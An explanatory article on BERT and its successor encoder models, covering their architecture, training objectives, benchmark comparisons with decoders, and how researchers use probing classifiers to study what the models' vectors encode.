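# BERT and its successors: what encoder language models encode and how researchers have probed them

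## How BERT works and why it became a general-purpose model

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that four researchers at Google released in October 2018. It takes a piece of text and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or word fragment. Other programs use these vectors to classify a sentence, pick out the names in it, or find the answer to a question in a paragraph. BERT itself was not built to write prose. It is the best-known encoder-only model, which is a transformer (a kind of neural network, explained below) that outputs one vector per token and can use all the other tokens, to the left and right, to compute each vector.

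Nobody designed these vectors for people to read. In the smaller version of BERT, each one has 768 numbers, none of them labelled "noun" or "plural", for example. Researchers have spent years devising tests to find out what information the numbers contain, and they have argued about how to interpret the results.

### From fixed word vectors to vectors in context

Earlier systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word in a vocabulary one vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, but a word has the same vector wherever it appears. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) shows that the nearest neighbours of "play" in GloVe include "game", "players" and "football", so the vector barely reflects the word's theatrical sense.

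Their own model, ELMo, computes a new vector for each occurrence. It consists of two language models, one that reads a sentence forwards and predicts the next word, and one that reads it backwards and predicts the previous word. Both are LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time and carry a running memory. With ELMo's vectors, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about baseball was a "play" in another sentence about baseball, and a Broadway "play" landed beside a sentence about actors. To use ELMo for a task, Peters and colleagues froze its weights and mixed its layers into one vector for each word $k$:

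$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the vector for word $k$ at layer $j$, the weights $s_j$ add up to one, and $\gamma$ scales the result. Training on the task sets $s_j$ and $\gamma$. A separate network designed for that task then takes the mixed vector as an extra input.

In June 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, which did away with most of the task-specific network. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next word, then continued training the same network on labelled examples of each task. But GPT processes text only from left to right, so the vector for a word can reflect the words before it but not the words after it.

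ELMo uses context from both sides of a word, but it runs its forward and backward halves separately and combines them only at the end. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) applied the same arrangement to transformers, with one stack that couldn't use later words and another that couldn't use earlier ones. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wanted a single stack in which left and right context mix at every layer.

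### One sentence through the encoder

BERT first cuts a sentence such as "the penguin is a flightless bird" into tokens with WordPiece, which has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and keeps common words whole but splits rarer ones. In an example from the BERT paper, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hashes mark the continuation of a word. BERT then adds two special tokens, which brings the total to nine. CLS (for "classification") goes at the front, and SEP (for "separator") goes at the end, or between two texts when the input is a pair.

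Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors. The token embedding depends on the vocabulary entry, the segment embedding on whether the token belongs to the first or second text, and the position embedding on the token's place in the sequence. The position embedding is necessary because attention does not otherwise account for word order. Without it, each word would have the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

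The nine vectors then pass through a stack of identical layers. The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built the transformer for translation, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to write the target. BERT keeps only the encoder. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, parallel units that weight how much each token draws on the others. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

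$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every query with every key, giving a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key (64 in BERT), keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the final multiplication uses those weights to average the values. Suppose the token "bird" puts weight 0.6 on "##less", 0.3 on "flight" and 0.1 on itself. The head's output for "bird" is 0.6 times the value vector for "##less", plus 0.3 times the one for "flight", plus 0.1 times the one for "bird".

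For a nine-token sentence, each attention head produces a table of 81 weights. Any of these weights can be large in BERT, whereas GPT sets the weights on later tokens to zero. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 such tables for the sentence.

The layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end, passes them through another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector the token came in with. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Vaswani and colleagues defined it as

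$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

BERT replaces the sharp cut-off at zero with a smoother function called GELU. The first matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second brings them back to 768. The layer again adds the result to the vector that entered this step, and it rescales the vector after each of these additions (layer normalisation). A token's representation, or hidden vector, at a given layer is the list of numbers that the layer assigns to that token in its context. After the twelfth layer, the model has nine final vectors, one for each token, including CLS and SEP.

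### Learning by filling gaps

A left-to-right model can train on ordinary text by predicting each next word, since that word is always hidden from it. With two-sided attention, the model can see the word it is meant to predict, even if each position is blocked from attending to itself. Suppose a model must predict "bird" from the surrounding tokens. In the first layer, the position of "flight" can attend to "bird". In the second layer, the position of "bird" can attend to "flight", whose vector now contains information about "bird". With more than one layer, the prediction therefore becomes trivial and the model learns nothing useful from it.

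Devlin and colleagues got round the problem by taking the word out of the input. They called the procedure masked language modelling (MLM) and compared it to the cloze test, the fill-in-the-gap exercise that Wilson Taylor described in 1953. For each training sequence, the procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random. Of the chosen tokens, it

- replaces 80% with a special MASK token,
- replaces 10% with a random token from the vocabulary,
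- leaves 10% as they are.

In a sequence of 512 tokens that comes to about 77 chosen positions, of which some 61 show MASK, 8 show a wrong word and 8 show the right one. The model has to recover the original token at all 77. An output layer, the MLM head, turns the final vector at each chosen position into probabilities over the whole vocabulary. If $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ the altered sequence, the loss is

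$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01, so training raises the probability the model gives to the original words.

MASK never occurs in ordinary text, and a model that had to make predictions only at MASK would have little need for good vectors for ordinary words. With the 80/10/10 split, any visible token might be wrong or might be one the model must predict, so the encoder has to maintain a contextual vector for every token. Devlin and colleagues found that the effect was modest. After further training on a task, a model that had always used MASK did about as well on sentence inference as one trained with the split (84.3% against 84.2%). It did slightly worse at recognising names from frozen vectors (94.0 against 94.9).

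BERT had a second training task, next-sentence prediction. Each training input has two stretches of text, A and B. Half the time B really follows A in the source, and half the time it comes from elsewhere in the corpus. In one of the paper's examples, A describes a man going to the store. The B that really follows says he bought a gallon of milk, while the unrelated B says that penguins are flightless. The model has to use only the final CLS vector to predict whether B follows A, and the finished model did so with 97 to 98% accuracy. The total training loss is the sum of the losses for the two tasks. Devlin and colleagues warned that, as a side effect, the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until further training on a task has reshaped it.

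### Size, data and results

Devlin and colleagues trained two versions of BERT. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, 12 heads per layer and 110 million parameters (the network's adjustable weights). They chose this size to match GPT. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers, 16 heads per layer and 340 million parameters. They trained both on the BooksCorpus, which has 800 million words, and the running text of English Wikipedia, which has 2.5 billion. Training took four days for each model and went over this text about 40 times. BERT-base used 16 of Google's TPU chips, and BERT-large used 64.

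BERT's results were a large improvement by the standards of 2018. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence is acceptable English. BERT-large scored 80.5 on its public leaderboard, compared with 72.8 for GPT. In SQuAD, a model has to find the stretch of a Wikipedia paragraph that answers a question, and the F1 score measures the overlap between the predicted answer and the correct one. A combination of seven BERT-large models, with extra training on another question set, scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for humans. On the second version of SQuAD, which includes questions that the paragraph does not answer, a single BERT-large scored 83.1, above the previous best of 78.0 but well below the human score of 89.5.

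Comparing BERT with GPT does not by itself show that two-sided attention caused BERT's better results, because BERT also trained on about four times as much text, in batches four times as large. Devlin and colleagues therefore retrained BERT-base with parts of its design removed and everything else held constant.

| Training recipe | MNLI (inference) | QNLI (does the sentence hold the answer?) | MRPC (paraphrase) | SST-2 (sentiment) | SQuAD (F1) |
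|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT-base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left-to-right, without next-sentence prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| The same, with a two-way LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Removing the right-hand context lowers the score by about 10 points on SQuAD and 9 on MRPC, but barely changes it on sentiment. The SQuAD drop is expected because a left-to-right model has to predict whether a word begins the answer before it has processed the rest of the sentence. Adding a bidirectional LSTM on top recovers much of that drop but doesn't improve results on the other tasks. The evidence for next-sentence prediction is weaker and rests mostly on a 3.5-point difference on QNLI. The other differences are 0.6 of a point or less, and the table gives no error ranges. Several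 later encoders dropped next-sentence prediction.

Devlin and colleagues also did not train the model closest to ELMo, a left-to-right and a right-to-left transformer side by side. They argued that such a pair would take twice as much computation as a single bidirectional transformer and be strictly less powerful. Their results are good evidence that right-hand context helps, but they do not show that it has to mix with left-hand context at every layer.

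### One model, many tasks

There are two ways to put a pretrained encoder to work. Fine-tuning continues the training of all its weights on labelled examples of one task, with a small new output layer on top. For a task with three possible answers, such as MNLI, the new layer for BERT-base is a matrix of 3 by 768, or 2,304 weights, which takes the final CLS vector and produces three scores. For SQuAD the additions are just two vectors, $S$ and $E$. The probability that the answer starts at token $i$, whose final vector is $T_i$, is

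$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

and $E$ does the same for the end of the answer. Starting from the pretrained model, anyone could reproduce each result in the paper in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU. Each task ends up with its own altered copy of BERT.

The alternative is to keep the encoder frozen and train a separate model on the vectors it produces, as Peters and colleagues did with ELMo. Devlin and colleagues tried both methods on recognising names of people, places and organisations in news text. Fine-tuned BERT-base scored an F1 of 96.4 on the development data. A two-layer LSTM on top of the frozen model scored 96.1 when it received the last four layers joined together, 95.6 with only the second-to-last layer and 94.9 with only the last. So most of the information the task needed was available before fine-tuning, and the second-to-last layer was a better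 source of it than the last. The same LSTM scored 91.0 from the input embeddings alone, before any of BERT's layers were applied, so some of the performance came from the LSTM itself.

Before BERT, a research group would typically design a separate architecture for each of these tasks. Afterwards, it could download one model and add an output layer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) named such systems foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data, generally without hand-made labels, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. BERT is the first example it lists. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considered "broad" and "wide range" too vague for a legal definition, and gave a model that only generates music as an example with a much narrower range of uses. BERT is small compared with later foundation models, and it needs labelled examples for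 each new task, whereas GPT-3 often needed only a written instruction. BERT still fits the definition, because its training text covers most subjects that people write about and its first paper alone adapted it to eleven tasks.

BERT's success on such a range of tasks also made people curious about what it had learned. It was trained only to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage followed another, without part-of-speech labels, parse trees or a dictionary. Yet it improved systems for judging grammaticality, inference and paraphrase. Filling in missing words well may require something like a grammar, or a very large stock of word associations may be enough. Benchmark scores cannot settle this, partly because fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, so a high score may reflect what the model learned from the task's own examples rather than from pretraining.

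A frozen encoder removes that difficulty, and Peters and colleagues had already used one in this way. They trained a simple linear classifier to name each word's part of speech from ELMo's vectors. It labeled 97.3% of words correctly using vectors from the first LSTM layer and 96.8% using those from the second, close to the accuracy of systems built for the task. Their classifier is an example of a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a frozen encoder's vectors.

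Researchers studied BERT in the same way on a much larger scale. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, surveyed more than 150 studies of it within two years of its release. They thought it was clear that BERT worked, but much less clear why. They pointed out that this was partly because models of this size are expensive to retrain with a single change. Most researchers therefore had to work with the finished model and infer what it had learned from its vectors, attention weights and predictions of missing words.

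## How later encoders changed BERT's recipe

Devlin and colleagues made many design choices at once when they built BERT, including the amount of training text, the two training tasks, the separate weights for each layer and how to represent token position. Later encoders changed a few of these at a time, usually to improve scores or use fewer computing resources. Most of the changes also affect what a researcher can measure inside the model.

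### More text and no next-sentence task

The first major revision kept BERT's architecture but changed how it was trained. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT under different settings and concluded that the original was "significantly undertrained". They trained their own model on over 160 GB of text, compared with 16 GB for BERT, and used batches of 8,000 sequences instead of 256.

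RoBERTa also changed how training text is masked. BERT's preprocessing made ten copies of each sequence, each with different masks, and training went over the text about 40 times, so each masked copy appeared four times. RoBERTa picks new masks every time a sequence comes up. This made little difference in a run of BERT's length. F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 78.3 to 78.7, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.3 to 84.0. It matters more in longer runs, where fixed masks would repeat many more times.

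Dropping next-sentence prediction helped slightly. A model trained without the task, on unbroken text from single documents, scored 84.7 on MNLI, compared with 84.0 for a model trained with the task on BERT's paired passages. Devlin and colleagues had found that dropping the task hurt performance. Liu and colleagues suggested that the earlier experiment may have removed the task's loss but kept the paired inputs, half of which join unrelated passages.

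RoBERTa's layers match BERT's in number and width, so researchers can run the same tests on both models. But RoBERTa's pretraining loss doesn't depend on the final vector of its opening token, the counterpart of BERT's CLS. Tests that look for sentence meaning in that vector are therefore using one that pretraining did not directly shape. RoBERTa also has a larger vocabulary, of 50,000 pieces built from bytes, and splits many words differently from BERT. Anyone comparing word vectors across the two models has to decide how to combine the pieces.

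### Shared layers and separate positions

BERT-large has 24 layers, each with its own weights. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied a single set of weights 24 times and also shrank the token embeddings. BERT-base stores 768 numbers for each of 30,000 vocabulary entries, about 23 million in all. ALBERT-base stores 128 per entry and expands them to 768 with a learned matrix, for a total of about 3.9 million (30,000 × 128 + 128 × 768). With both changes, ALBERT-large has 18 million parameters, about one-eighteenth as many as BERT-large.

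ALBERT-large still runs 24 layers of computation, so sharing weights between them mostly saves memory. The version of ALBERT that clearly beat BERT-large uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. It scored 1.4 points higher on MNLI and 8.4 points higher on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, but it processed its training data about three times more slowly.

Because ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, a claim about its "layer 5" can only be about a stage in the computation, whereas in BERT it can also be about a particular set of weights. If an ALBERT attention head links verbs to their objects on the third pass, the same head is also applied on the tenth, but to different vectors. Lan and colleagues found that ALBERT's vectors changed much more smoothly from layer to layer than BERT's, although they oscillated rather than converging.

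ALBERT also replaces BERT's next-sentence task with a harder version. In BERT's version, the unrelated passage comes from a different document, so a model can answer from the topic alone. ALBERT receives two consecutive passages and has to predict whether they are in their original order. A model trained on BERT's task did no better than chance on ALBERT's. BERT's high accuracy on next-sentence prediction is therefore weak evidence that it tracks how one passage leads to the next.

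*DeBERTa* (2020) changed how position enters the model. BERT mixes position into each token's vector at the start. DeBERTa keeps a content vector for each token and has separate vectors for relative positions, such as "two places to the left". *Automated Essay Scoring in Argumentative Writing* (2023), which applied DeBERTa to student essays, gives the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ in simplified form as

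$$A_{i,j} = H_i H_j^{\top} + H_i P_{j|i}^{\top} + P_{i|j} H_j^{\top}$$

Here $H_i$ is the content vector of token $i$, and $P_{j|i}$ is the vector for the position of $j$ relative to $i$. The first term compares the two tokens' content. The other two compare the content of one token with the relative position of the other, so a head can give more weight to, say, the token just before a noun. The model adds absolute positions only just before it predicts the masked words.

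A large DeBERTa trained on half as much data as RoBERTa scored 91.1 on MNLI, compared with RoBERTa-large's 90.2. DeBERTa's separation of content and position is also useful to researchers, because its content vectors start without word order, so any they later contain must have come through attention. BERT's vectors include word order from the start, so finding it there is unsurprising.

### Detecting replaced words

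During training, BERT is scored only on the 15% of tokens it has to predict. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) replaced this task with one that scores every token. A small generator, itself a masked language model, fills the gaps in a sentence with plausible words. A larger discriminator then classifies each token as original or replaced. Given "the penguin is a flightless [gap]", the generator might produce "animal" instead of "bird". The discriminator should label "animal" as replaced and the other words as original. If the generator produces "bird", that token counts as original too.

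Let $x$ be the original sequence, $x^{c}$ the version with replacements, and $D(x^{c},t)$ the probability the discriminator gives to token $t$ being original. Its loss for one sequence is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Disc}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}(x^{c}_t = x_t)\log D(x^{c},t) + \mathbb{1}(x^{c}_t \neq x_t)\log\big(1-D(x^{c},t)\big)\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the discriminator gives "animal" a 0.9 probability of being original, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1, it adds about 0.1. Training minimises the generator's masked-word loss plus 50 times $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Disc}}$. The generator learns only to predict the masked words, not to fool the discriminator.

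At the size of BERT-base, ELECTRA averaged 85.0 on GLUE, compared with 82.2 for BERT. To find where the gain came from, Clark and colleagues computed the discriminator's loss on only the 15% of tokens that the generator had filled, and the score fell to 82.4. A model that predicted the original identity of every token in the altered text reached 84.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning from every token. A 14-million-parameter version of ELECTRA, trained for four days on one GPU, scored 79.9, compared with 75.1 for a BERT of the same size trained with the same amount of compute.

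After training, Clark and colleagues discarded the generator and kept the discriminator, which has no MLM head, so fill-in-the-blank tests do not work on it directly. As a substitute, *ELECTRA is a Zero-Shot Learner, Too* (2022) inserts a candidate word into the sentence and uses the discriminator's prediction of whether it belongs there.

The change of task may also affect the final layer. DeBERTaV3, which combines DeBERTa's attention with ELECTRA's task, is among the best encoders at classification but poor at retrieval (finding the documents relevant to a query). Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, fine-tuned several encoders to represent each document as one vector. On BEIR, a collection of search tasks, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 and the original BERT-base 38.9.

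Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, blame the training task. The discriminator gives only one yes-or-no answer per token, so its last layer does not have to retain which word was there or what surrounded it. DeBERTa models trained on masked words do not have the problem, which suggests that DeBERTa's architecture is not the cause. The team added a second task, in which the model reconstructs each word from the final vectors of two tokens on either side of it. Their 31-million-parameter encoder then matched a masked-word encoder of similar size on embedding tasks (51.1 against 50.9) and beat it on GLUE (86.0 against 83.5).

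This fits their explanation, but one of Warner and colleagues' results complicates it. When the model stored a vector for every token in each document, DeBERTaV3-base scored 47.1 on BEIR, close to BERT's 49.0. That test used a different fine-tuning method, with a stronger retrieval model as teacher, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that fine-tuning can recover much of what the last layer seems to lack.

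### Smaller models and more languages

DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019, has six layers where BERT-base has twelve. It learned by distillation, in which a small student model copies the outputs of a larger teacher. If the teacher gives word $w$ the probability $t_w$ in some gap and the student gives it $s_w$, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}} = -\sum_{w} t_w \log s_w$$

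DistilBERT is trained to match the probabilities BERT assigns to possible words. If BERT gives "bird" 0.7, "animal" 0.2 and "creature" 0.1, DistilBERT learns that "animal" was also a reasonable guess, whereas ordinary training would teach it only that the answer was "bird". *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) tested both models under the same conditions. DistilBERT averaged 81.5 on GLUE and BERT-base 84.7, and they were almost level on retrieval (40.8 and 41.2). DistilBERT produces similar outputs with six layers instead of twelve, so findings about what a particular BERT layer does cannot be assumed to hold for it.

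Multilingual BERT applied the original recipe to Wikipedia in 104 languages, with one shared vocabulary and no translated sentence pairs. XLM-R took the same approach in 2019 with RoBERTa's training method and web text in 100 languages. Both models represent some syntax in similar ways across languages. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) points out that many languages have to share a fixed number of parameters, which can hurt those with rich word endings or little training text. Almost six years after XLM-R's release, *mmBERT* (2025) still described it as the state of the art.

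### ModernBERT and the encoders that followed

By December 2024, most research had moved to decoder-only models such as GPT, which generate text and attend only to earlier tokens, but many working systems still ran on the 2018 BERT. That month, Warner and colleagues released ModernBERT, an encoder that borrows heavily from newer decoders. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens of mainly English text and code, and it accepts inputs of 8,192 tokens, sixteen times BERT's limit. Its training hides 30% of tokens instead of BERT's 15% and drops the next-sentence task.

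ModernBERT adds no position embedding. It uses rotary positions, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's place in the sequence. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

$$(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k) = q^{\top} R_{n-m}\, k$$

The positions therefore affect the score only through the distance $n-m$.

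The attention pattern is also new. Each token can attend to the whole input in every third layer, but only within a window of 128 tokens in the other layers. For a full-length input, a head in a global layer compares about 67 million pairs of tokens, while a head in a local layer compares about one million.

ModernBERT-base averaged 88.4 on GLUE, just above DeBERTaV3-base at 88.1. On a consumer graphics card, it was slower than BERT-base on texts of exactly 512 tokens, processing 148,000 tokens a second compared with BERT-base's 180,000. It was much faster on texts of mixed length, at 147,000 compared with 90,000, because BERT pads short texts with blank tokens and then processes those too.

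An attention head in one of ModernBERT's local layers cannot connect words hundreds of tokens apart, so a missing link between them is not evidence about what the model learned. Most tests of grammar use single short sentences, in which the local attention window excludes no words, so their results may not show how the model handles long documents.

Several more encoders followed in 2025. NeoBERT has 250 million parameters and keeps the vector width of BERT-base, so it can replace BERT-base in existing systems. EuroBERT covers European and other widely spoken languages and comes in sizes up to 2.1 billion parameters. mmBERT is a ModernBERT-style model trained on 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Its share of masked words was lowered as training went on.

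Most encoders released in 2026 adapt ModernBERT, which *MoganBert-TR* (2026) calls the "de facto basis" for language-specific encoders. *moBERTo* (2026) continued training ModernBERT on Portuguese, and *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) built Icelandic models ranging from 12 million to 1 billion parameters. *MrBERT* (2026) trained encoders whose vectors users can shorten to save storage.

Newer and larger encoders do not always perform better. Liquid AI fine-tuned 14 models on 17 classification tasks, some of them multilingual. According to gmagazine, the 2.1-billion-parameter EuroBERT averaged 72.2 and the 610-million-parameter version 75.9, while XLM-R large scored 81.3 and ModernBERT-large 81.7. Liquid AI had an interest in the outcome because it released its own encoders in 2026, although it published its code and raw results.

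### Encoders and decoders on the same data

Most comparisons of encoders with decoders use models that also differ in data, size and training method. Weller and colleagues removed these differences with Ettin, a set of paired models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair share an architecture and training text, but the encoder attends in both directions and predicts masked words, while the decoder attends only to earlier words and predicts the next one. Weller and colleagues also converted each decoder into an encoder by training it further, on 50 billion tokens for most sizes and a third of that for the 1B model.

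| Model size | Type | MNLI (accuracy) | Retrieval (nDCG@10) | Generative tasks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | Encoder | 89.2 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| 150M | Decoder | 85.6 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| 150M | Converted decoder | 85.8 | 39.5 | 43.7 |
| 400M | Encoder | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| 400M | Decoder | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 400M | Converted decoder | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| 1B | Encoder | 91.8 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
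| 1B | Decoder | 89.9 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| 1B | Converted decoder | 89.0 | 43.2 | 52.5 |

The retrieval measure, nDCG@10, is higher when a system places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. Encoders are better at classification and retrieval at every size, and decoders are better at generative tasks by a margin that grows to 8.3 points. Weller and colleagues emphasise that the 400M encoder beats the 1B decoder on MNLI. But they could train the 1B models on only a third as much text, so the fairer example is the 150M encoder, which beats a 400M decoder trained on the same amount (89.2 to 88.2).

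Their conclusion that conversion is inferior holds clearly for MNLI but is much weaker for retrieval, where the gap at 1B is only 0.1. *New Encoders for German Trained from Scratch* (2025) reported similar results. A German encoder with 1 billion parameters beat a converted 7-billion-parameter decoder on a general language benchmark (0.808 to 0.787) but scored slightly lower on embedding tasks (0.551 to 0.557).

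Mixing the two objectives may also help. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) trained existing ModernBERT-style encoders on next-word prediction for a period before returning them to masked-word prediction. This worked better than training on masked words throughout, so Ettin's results do not show that an encoder should train only on masked words.

### Where encoders are still used

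Hugging Face, the main public library of models, recorded 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 alone, according to Weller and colleagues. That count includes automated downloads and doesn't measure the number of users, but the model was clearly still widely used. Warner and colleagues found that more than half of the library's 100 most downloaded models in late 2024 were encoders for retrieval.

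Encoders suit retrieval because they can process each document once, and the resulting vectors can be stored. A new query then takes one more run of the model and a comparison with the stored vectors. Many chatbots search documents this way before they answer. Developers also use encoders to pick out names, to route requests and to block toxic prompts before they reach a larger model. Filtering training text is a similar job on a larger scale. For example, the Portuguese corpus for moBERTo was filtered with classifiers that identify educational and scientific pages.

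These jobs involve a great deal of text and a short answer, so running costs matter a lot. At the speed Warner and colleagues measured, ModernBERT-base could process a billion tokens in about two hours on one consumer graphics card. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Encoders for Fast Long-Context Inference on CPU* (2026) is aimed at machines without a graphics card. Encoders no longer have the best scores where cost matters less. Weller and colleagues noted in 2025 that the top models on the main embedding leaderboard had at least 7 billion parameters and came from decoders. They thought a 3-billion-parameter encoder would probably beat those models, but they had not trained one.

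### What carries over from BERT

Most research on what encoders represent used the 2018 BERT, so its results may not hold for the models people now deploy. Ettin provides some direct evidence that the training objective matters even when the data and architecture stay the same. Weller and colleagues had Ettin's encoders and decoders choose pronouns in sentences about people's occupations. Both favoured male pronouns, but the encoders chose gender-neutral ones much more often. Part of this difference could come from the method, since the encoders filled a gap while the decoders compared whole sentences.

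Some findings about BERT may well apply to its successors, especially RoBERTa, which shares BERT's architecture and main training task. There is less reason to expect this of ALBERT's repeated layers, ELECTRA's final vectors or ModernBERT's local attention, and the only way to find out is to repeat the experiment on each model. Ettin makes some of these checks easier because Weller and colleagues released 236 checkpoints of each model, along with the training data in the order the models saw it.

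## Probing classifiers and what it means to encode a property

Most researchers who study what an encoder has learned use probes, like the linear classifier that Peters and colleagues trained on ELMo's vectors. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 studies of what language models have learned about language and found that 74% used classifiers of this kind. They searched mainly for the words "probe" and "probing", which probably raised the figure. Probes take little compute to train, but it is easy to read too much into their scores.

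### The parts of a probing experiment

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method in a common notation. An encoder $f$ turns a text $x$ into vectors, and $f_l(x)$ is its output at layer $l$. A researcher chooses a property $z$, such as part of speech, and collects texts with labels for it. The probe $g$ takes $f_l(x)$ and predicts the label. Training picks, from some family of classifiers $\mathcal{G}$, the one with the lowest average loss on $n$ labelled examples:

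$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(f_l(x_i)),\, z_i\big)$$

Only the probe's weights change. The researcher then scores the probe on examples it was not trained on, usually by accuracy or F1.

A probe's score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the encoder. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with. A lower baseline might be the score from always guessing the most common label, from probing simpler vectors, or from probing an encoder with random weights. An upper bound might be human accuracy or the score of the best system built for the task.

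### A part-of-speech probe on one layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether part of speech can be read from the sixth layer of BERT-base. The Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled text, gives each word one of 45 tags. The researcher runs BERT on each sentence and keeps the layer-6 vector $h$ for each word, which has 768 numbers. A linear probe has one weight vector $w_t$ and one bias $b_t$ for each tag $t$:

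$$p(t \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_t \cdot h + b_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(w_{t'} \cdot h + b_{t'})}$$

A linear probe that assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags to a 768-dimensional BERT-base vector has 45 × 768 + 45 = 34,605 parameters, about 0.03% of BERT-base's total. If "play" in "the play was too long" gets a score of 5 for noun, 3 for verb and very low scores for everything else, the probe gives noun a probability of about 0.88. It scores noun above verb exactly when $(w_{\text{noun}} - w_{\text{verb}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{noun}} - b_{\text{verb}})$ is above zero, where $h$ is the word's vector and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias for each tag. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if a flat boundary through the 768-dimensional space separates most nouns from most verbs.

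In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu et al. (2019) trained linear probes on every layer of BERT-base. The probe on the best layer tagged parts of speech in the Penn Treebank with 96.95% accuracy, compared with 97.96% for the best earlier system without pretraining. The same kind of probe scored 90.49% on GloVe's fixed word vectors.

GloVe ignores context, but it also differs from BERT in its training text and vector size, so a better baseline is BERT's own token embeddings, often called layer 0. At layer 0, "play" has the same vector in "the play was too long" and "they play chess", so the probe has to give it the same tag both times. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *What do you learn from context?*, using a somewhat larger probe and a different corpus. They got an F1 of 88.4 from BERT-base's embeddings and 96.7 from a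 mixture of all its layers. Most of the score therefore comes from knowing which word it is. Context closes about 70% of the remaining gap to an F1 of 100, a substantial effect but a smaller one than a score of 97 alone might suggest.

### Properties of whole sentences

Some probes test a single vector for an entire sentence. Shortly before BERT appeared, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, built ten tasks of this kind, each with 100,000 training sentences:

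- Two concern the surface of the sentence: its length, and which of 1,000 words it contains.
- Three concern syntax: whether two neighbouring words have changed places, how deep the parse tree is, and which phrases make up its top level.
- Five concern meaning, at least loosely: the tense of the main verb, whether its subject and its object are singular or plural, whether a word has been replaced by an odd one, and whether two clauses have been swapped.

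Conneau and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts. In the tense task, no form of a main verb appears in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe cannot memorise that "walked" is past. Even so, the average of a sentence's fixed word vectors gave 89.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and an LSTM trained to translate English into French gave 89.5%. A probe can do well without any information about which verb is the main one because writers rarely mix tenses. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs.

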